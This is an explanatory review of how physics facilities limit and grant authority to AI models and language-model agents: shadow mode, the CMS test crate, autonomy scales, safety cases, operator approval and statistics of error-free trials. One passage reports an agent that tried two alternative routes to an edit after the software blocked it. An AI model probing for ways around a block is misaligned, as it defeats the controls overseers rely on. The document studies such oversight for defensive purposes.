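Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, which is a reason for caution, although the paper lists 16 faults found during the work, many of them in that software. Nobody deliberately tried to break through the safety layer. Some of the laboratory's rules, including how fast the power may rise, were written policies that the operator had to apply because they were not built into the software.

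### Do firm limits make a reliable model unnecessary?

If nothing a model outputs can damage the machine, a facility might not need to know how often the model is wrong, which would save a lot of testing. According to gHale, installing PACMAN's first model took months and the second took a couple of days. Rothstein describes putting a model on the tokamak one week and a retrained one the next. A team that replaces its model every week can't test each one for months, but the limits stay the same, so engineers need to test them only once.

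For equipment damage, this argument is mostly right. A limit on current protects a magnet however good or bad the model is. The argument fails when nobody foresaw the danger, or when commands are harmless separately but not together. APEXA blocks a move across 80% of a motor's range, but its rule on move size would allow two moves of 40%. The destination is within the permitted range either way, so the rule on move size matters only if something is in the path.

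The argument is wrong for scientific errors, which can occur while the system stays within its limits. The 20% error in the mirrors broke no limit. A collider trigger that discards the only trace of a new particle doesn't break one either, because discarding collisions is its normal function. A disruption predictor can also do harm by failing to send a command, which a limit on commands can't prevent.

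A guard that confirms a tool has run doesn't show whether the result is meaningful. Tripathi and colleagues give the example of refinement, in which software adjusts a model of a crystal until it matches the measured diffraction. The software needs a starting value, and if that value is too far from the true one, the fit may report success and return roughly the same number. If an agent starts with an atomic spacing of 5.40 ångströms and gets back 5.40, it can report that output accurately and still have learned nothing from the data. Running the fit again from 5.35 and 5.45 would show whether the answer depends on the starting value. The team scored only whether APEXA completed these tasks, not whether its answers were accurate.

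Even when external limits prevent damage, an unreliable model wastes time by triggering them. If a tuning program trips the interlock once in every 20 settings and the beam takes ten minutes to recover, the accelerator loses 50 minutes of beam time over 100 settings. Operators who lose that much time every day may loosen the limits, and the model's errors can then damage the equipment.

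## How much authority a model is given, and on what evidence

Even with firm limits in place, a facility has to decide how much *authority* to give a system, meaning which actions it may take without a person's approval. Authority is different from *capability*, which is what the system can do well. SLAC's fault finder can identify a failing radio-frequency station but can't switch it off, so it has capability without authority. A scripted scan has the authority to move motors all night but lacks the capability to detect that the sample has fallen off.

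Facilities need to decide beforehand what evidence would justify giving a model more authority. Although improving a model's capability can take months of engineering, giving it more authority may take only one change to a permission setting.

### From simulation to action

Engineers usually give a model authority in stages. Suppose they have written a program that tilts a mirror to keep an X-ray beam centred on a sample.

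In simulation, researchers can jam a motor or cut off a beam a thousand times without harming anything, and see the effect of each of the program's moves. But the simulator may leave out something important, such as slack in the gears that turn a mirror.

*Replay* means running the program on recorded data, which contains real noise and real faults. Gravitational-wave teams test their searches this way, adding signals to the recordings. Replay is less useful for a program that acts on the experiment, because the recording doesn't show the effects of its actions. If the program would have tilted a mirror at 10:05, the recording from 10:06 still shows the beam without the tilt.

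In *live running without authority*, often called shadow mode, the program receives data as the experiment produces them, and engineers log its outputs but don't act on them. This tests whether the program works with the real connections and timing and with the machine in its current state, but it can't show what would have happened if engineers had acted on the outputs.

At the *advice* stage, operators see the program's outputs and decide what to do, as they do with SLAC's fault finder. This stage shows whether operators understand the outputs and find them useful. It can also make the program look better than it is, because bad advice doesn't affect the beam when operators ignore it. A facility that doesn't record the advice operators reject will underestimate the error rate.

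Finally, the program may *act within limits*. Engineers can now see the real consequences of its actions, but only of those they allow. Letting the program tilt the mirror by up to a tenth of a degree provides little evidence about what would happen if it could tilt the mirror by a full degree.

### The CMS test crate

CMS ran its anomaly-detection network AXOL1TL without authority in 2023, before using it to select collisions. An error in the real trigger can cause "dead time", when the detector permanently loses data (Zipper, 2023, *Testing a Neural Network for Anomaly Detection in the CMS Global Trigger*). CMS therefore used a test crate, a set of electronics identical to the boards that make the final first-stage decision. The crate receives the same live data, but its output can't cause the detector to record anything.

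Before installing the network, engineers simulated the chip's circuit on recorded events, and its selections exactly matched those of a separate software copy of the network. Small disagreements appeared when the network ran on the crate.

| Anomaly score above | Events the chip selected | Events the software copy selected | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 250 | 742 | 741 | 19 |
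| 25 | 21,236 | 21,229 | 253 |
| 5 | 25,468 | 25,481 | 93 |

At a threshold of 250, the chip and the software disagreed on 19 events, although their totals differed by only one. Ten events must have passed only on the chip and nine only in the software, so engineers who compared only the totals would have missed almost all of these errors. Because the disagreements clustered near the thresholds, Zipper suspects a rounding problem, which the simulation had not revealed.

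The crate also let engineers check the network's selection rates about every 20 seconds during collisions. The rates rose and fell with beam intensity, as expected. However, that network had been trained on 2018 data, and CMS planned to update it before using it in 2024. The trial is therefore better evidence about the hardware and the monitoring than about the network that CMS later put into service.

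The crate couldn't save events, so an event was saved only if the real trigger kept it for another reason, such as random sampling. Physicists therefore lost most of the events that only AXOL1TL would have selected, which were the ones they most wanted to see. To collect them, they had to give the network some authority over which events were saved.

In 2024, CMS let an anomaly-detection network add events to the recorded data but not reject any. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* reports that the network ran stably during data-taking. According to Giacalone, ATLAS was more cautious with its anomaly trigger, GELATO, and kept its rate far below the target while studying how to raise it.

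### Six levels of autonomy

Le Houx proposes a scale called BASE (Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments), which adapts the levels that carmakers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | Name | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Nothing by itself; a person aligns the sample and takes the data |
| 1 | Scripted | Runs fixed commands, whatever the data show |
| 2 | Reflexive | Adjusts to simple readings, for example to focus the beam |
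| 3 | Heuristic | Interprets reconstructed data and looks for features the user has chosen, under stated conditions |
| 4 | Supervisory | Plans a campaign across many samples, while a person can veto major changes |
| 5 | Autonomous | Forms hypotheses, tests them and revises its own models without people |

Le Houx classifies some existing systems, most of them at Level 2, and considers Level 5 too risky for a facility that many teams share.

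The scale mixes capability with authority. Le Houx assigns Level 3 to a program that uses a theory of magnetism to look for a magnetic transition, and slightly above Level 2 to one that chooses scan points by statistical uncertainty. Both programs choose the next measurement, so the difference in level doesn't show which actions either program may take without approval.

Levels are also hard to compare between facilities. *Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community* (Reimann, Miyahara and colleagues, 2026) defines a different set of levels for accelerators, also numbered 0 to 5. It reports 29 responses collected around a workshop in September 2025. More than a third of the accelerators were at Level 1, only the LHC was at Level 4, and none was at Level 5. Two accelerators each had two independent raters, who differed by one level in four of six comparisons.

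Fermilab uses a third scale, whose highest level is 4. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2026) puts most of the laboratory's automation at Level 1 or below. Because the scales differ, a facility that orders a "Level 3" system should name the scale and, preferably, list the permitted actions.

### Why visitors can't train a model on site

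Le Houx wrote a separate scale for shared facilities because existing scales assume the scientist owns the instrument. The owner of an electron microscope can set it aside for weeks while a program learns by trial and error. A visiting team has 48 to 96 hours of beam time, so 12 hours of training would use an eighth to a quarter of it.

Le Houx concludes that a program has to work as soon as it arrives, so it must be trained beforehand in simulation. This is convincing for methods that need thousands of attempts, but less so for those that learn quickly. The steering controller at CERN's AWAKE experiment learned in half an hour, and Argonne's DONUT trains on an experiment's first scans.

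The short visits also make it harder to collect evidence. A visiting team can't spend two days running a program in shadow mode before trusting it, but the facility's staff could test it that way by logging its outputs during many teams' experiments.

### The operating domain and the safety case

An *operating domain* is the stated range of conditions within which a system may act by itself. For a beamline, it might cover powder samples, a range of X-ray energies and stage movements of up to 5 millimetres. Le Houx proposes returning control to a person immediately if the system leaves this domain, the data become too unfamiliar for the model, or the loop becomes too slow to follow the process.

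Handing control to a scientist works only if one is ready to take over. A scientist called to the controls after six uneventful hours may need several minutes to understand the situation. The system needs a safe state to hold in the meantime, and the X-ray mirror coating machine had none. The system also has to detect that it has left its permitted range. If the energy reading is wrong, the system may continue to act outside that range while its checks pass.

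Research often aims to go beyond known conditions, but a program that looks for surprising data may pursue detector glitches instead. Le Houx suggests treating a surprise as a possible discovery only if the instrument is behaving normally, as judged by the beam's intensity, the detector's saturation and the accuracy of the motors, and otherwise as a fault. Even when the instrument seems normal, the program should check the calibration before accepting the result. Le Houx would also keep experiments on unknown kinds of failure at Level 3, where a person validates the results, and allow Level 4 only for routine work such as mapping.

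A *safety case* is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. For the mirror program, engineers might argue that a mechanical stop keeps the beam from hitting the detector's frame. They might also cite 300 tests as evidence that the shutter closes within a second if the data stop. If a team later brings a larger sample holder that the beam could hit, the engineers have to revise the argument, even though the program hasn't changed.

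Le Houx would require a safety case before a Level 4 system runs on an expensive beamline. An agent would also have to pass a test on a virtual beamline, a simulation that includes the motors and their possible failures, before it could control any hardware. The test would penalise agents that don't switch to a safe fallback when their model stops matching the experiment.

After an accident, Le Houx would use the simulation to decide who is liable. The facility calculates

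surprise = −ln(probability the simulator gave to what happened)

and compares it with a limit set in advance. Suppose the limit is 7, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 1,100. If the simulator had given a collision a 5% chance, the surprise is 3, and the user is liable for ignoring the prediction. If it had given the collision a one-in-a-million chance, the surprise is 13.8, and the facility is liable for a misleading simulator.

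This rule conflicts with another in the same paper, which makes the facility responsible whenever its hardware fails to block an unsafe command. A facility would have to choose between them before an accident. The scheme is still a proposal, and Le Houx reports no trial of the certification test.

### Three ways to limit a language-model agent

At the Advanced Light Source, a beam interruption usually lasts at least half an hour and affects dozens of experiments. Hellert and colleagues therefore designed the facility's AI assistant to write a complete plan before using any tool. The plan lists each step and the information it needs, so an operator can inspect or change it. The assistant may read data freely but needs an operator's approval to change anything on the machine.

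In the published demonstration, a user asked the AI system to open and close the magnets that produce X-rays for the beamlines, measuring the beam's size at 30 positions in each direction. One approved script can therefore move a magnet about 60 times. The experiment worked and produced consistent plots for all the magnets.

Hellert and colleagues report that preparing the experiment took a few minutes instead of several hours. The longer time is an estimate of what an expert would normally need, since nobody prepared the same experiment by hand for comparison. They don't report how often the assistant's plans were wrong or how often operators rejected them. Berkeley Lab, which runs the light source, says that other accelerators, fusion facilities and observatories are adopting the software behind the assistant.

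Lightfall, another system at the Advanced Light Source, gives its agent more freedom. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at one beamline since early 2026. The agent asks for a yes or no in the chat window before high-stakes actions, such as moving a motor further than a set distance or aborting a scan and resetting it. The software logs every tool call with its settings and the name of the logged-in user. Pandolfi and colleagues write that these controls reduce mistakes and provide accountability but are not a safety mechanism. They leave safety to the motor controllers and separate hardware.

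In May 2026, the agent set up and launched an automatic scan with two real motors after a single request. With a developer present, scientists also made about 10 to 20 informal requests for it to change their control panels. The team reports no success rate for these requests.

In one of these requests, a scientist asked for a panel to control the transfer of samples. The agent matched each named movement to a motor, flagged one match as uncertain, and got another wrong without flagging it. The scientist noticed and corrected both. Without the correction, someone using the panel could have moved the wrong motor. A log can't prevent that, and the confirmation rule might not have either, because it applies to the agent's own calls.

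Later in the session, the software blocked the agent from editing a label. The agent tried two other routes to the same change, and the software blocked those too, so it stopped and asked the user what to do. Blocking only the first route would not have prevented the edit. Pandolfi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a tested policy for when the agent may act unattended.

Fermilab's guidance is the most restrictive. Miceli and colleagues say that staff should treat all language model outputs as "suggestions requiring human oversight and testing". Colleagues must review code written by a model just as they review other code. For other kinds of automation, the paper recommends a sign-off before engineers prepare a model for operation, two named owners for each system, and a control panel from which operators can pause a model or, for more advanced ones, change its level of autonomy.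 These are plans for a future control system, so there are no results yet.

### Does human approval make an agent safe?

Human approval protects a machine if the person has time to review the action, sees the relevant evidence, can judge it, and will sometimes refuse. If any of these conditions fails, approval delays the action but does little to protect the machine.

A person usually has time to review a plan that an agent takes minutes to prepare, but never has time to review decisions at a collider trigger. Between these extremes, it depends on how many requests the agent makes. If an agent makes 300 moves in an eight-hour shift and each takes 20 seconds to review, someone spends 100 minutes approving them. Lightfall avoids this by asking for approval only for large moves, so small moves that are wrong go through without review.

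Reviewers often have incomplete evidence, because an agent's plan shows what it intends to do but not whether its assumptions are true. The first recipe for the X-ray mirrors was arithmetically correct but used an outdated deposition rate, so a careful reviewer would probably have approved it. The scientist at Brookhaven caught the wrong step size from a plot of the measurements, not from the agent's report. Reviewers should therefore see some data that the agent hasn't summarised.

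Judging an AI agent's plan can take expertise that the person on shift doesn't have. The Advanced Light Source has more than 230,000 control-system variables, and Hellert and colleagues write that operators often rely on specialists for unusual work. An agent's plan may combine several specialties. Fermilab already limits operators' authority for a similar reason. New operators there work under supervision and experienced ones don't, according to *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), which draws on interviews with 15 operators. A sensible rule would be to let people approve only plans they could carry out unsupervised.

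The hardest condition to verify is that people will refuse wrong outputs. No one seems to have published how often operators at a physics facility approve them, so the evidence has to come from other settings.

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) asked professional pilots to choose an airport for a diverted flight. Hanover was a poor choice because it was running out of capacity. One of eight pilots without AI support chose it, compared with three, four and six of eight in groups that used different versions of an AI aid. With such small groups, only the largest difference is hard to explain by chance, which would produce a difference at least that large about 2% of the time. One version gave no recommendation, but the study suggests that what it highlighted on the screen could still influence pilots.

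People who trust a system more seem to check it less. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.78 between users' trust in an AI assistant and their over-reliance on it. These correlations were calculated from averages at each level of trust, so they probably overstate how well trust predicts one person's behavior. If the pattern holds in control rooms, a long run of good plans would make an operator less likely to catch the first bad one.

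Other studies are more encouraging about people's judgement. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a field study in a British air traffic control room, found that controllers keep refining their sense of when to trust their tools as part of their daily work, but it doesn't give a rate of missed errors. In a question-answering task, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that people missed 3.9% of opportunities to benefit from an AI's help and that it misled them in 1.7%. It also cites a review that found that relying on AI too little is more common than relying on it too much.

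At some accelerators, the more immediate problem may be that operators rely on AI too little. *Practical Requirements for AI in Accelerator Operations* (Ripman, 2026) discusses what SLAC's operators need before they can have confidence in AI tools, which suggests that many don't have it yet. But even operators who distrust the tools now may not review their output carefully after the tools have worked well for a year.

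Facilities could measure how often operators catch wrong plans by adding known errors to some plans during simulator training and counting how many the operators reject. Suppose 1% of an agent's plans are wrong. If operators reject three-quarters of the wrong plans, 0.25% of all plans are both wrong and approved. If they reject only a quarter, as in the worst group of pilots, the figure is 0.75%, and requiring approval has helped fairly little.

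### How many error-free trials are enough?

To let an agent act without approval, a facility needs to know that it rarely fails. If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, engineers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%. For small p, that takes about

n = 3 / p

The table shows how long this would take for one-hour experiments, like the one at the Advanced Light Source, and for software changes that take 22 minutes, the median for Brookhaven's agents. The times are calculated for trials that run one after another, day and night.

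| Tolerated failure rate | Error-free trials | One-hour experiments | 22-minute changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 2.5 days | 22 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 12.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 125 days | 46 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 1.3 years |

No visiting team gets enough beam time to demonstrate even a failure rate of 1 in 100. A collider trigger makes 30,000 decisions in less than a millisecond, so engineers can test it on far more cases, provided they can tell which decisions were wrong.

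By this standard, the published evidence for language-model agents at beamlines and accelerators is limited. One successful experiment rules out only failure rates above 95%. Twenty error-free requests would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 14%, and Lightfall's 10 to 20 requests included at least one error that the agent didn't flag. The same formula applies to people, so operators who rejected all ten planted errors in a test might still accept about one in four.

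A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4.7 / p, or 470 for a failure rate p of 1 in 100. If engineers change the model in response, they must restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. If the likely errors depend on the sample, three hundred good measurements of one sample are closer to one trial than to three hundred. Trials go out of date as the machine drifts. "Error-free" means only that nobody noticed an error, so a facility needs an independent check on at least some of the results. When the aim is to stop requiring operators' approval, a bad recommendation still counts as a failure even if operators correct it before it does harm.

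Engineers can run thousands of simulated trials overnight, including ones that would be dangerous on real equipment, but these trials measure the failure rate only in the simulator. Engineers can use them to find failures, then run live trials to check whether the simulator predicted the results correctly.

A facility can grant authority one action at a time, because the tolerable failure rate depends on the harm a failure would cause. If a wrong scan point wastes ten seconds, a failure rate of 1 in 20 may be acceptable, and 60 varied trials would be enough to let an agent choose scan points by itself. For years, the same agent might still need approval for each motor move close to the detector. If the agent's inputs start to drift, operators can limit it to giving advice, even on scan points, until engineers have retested it.
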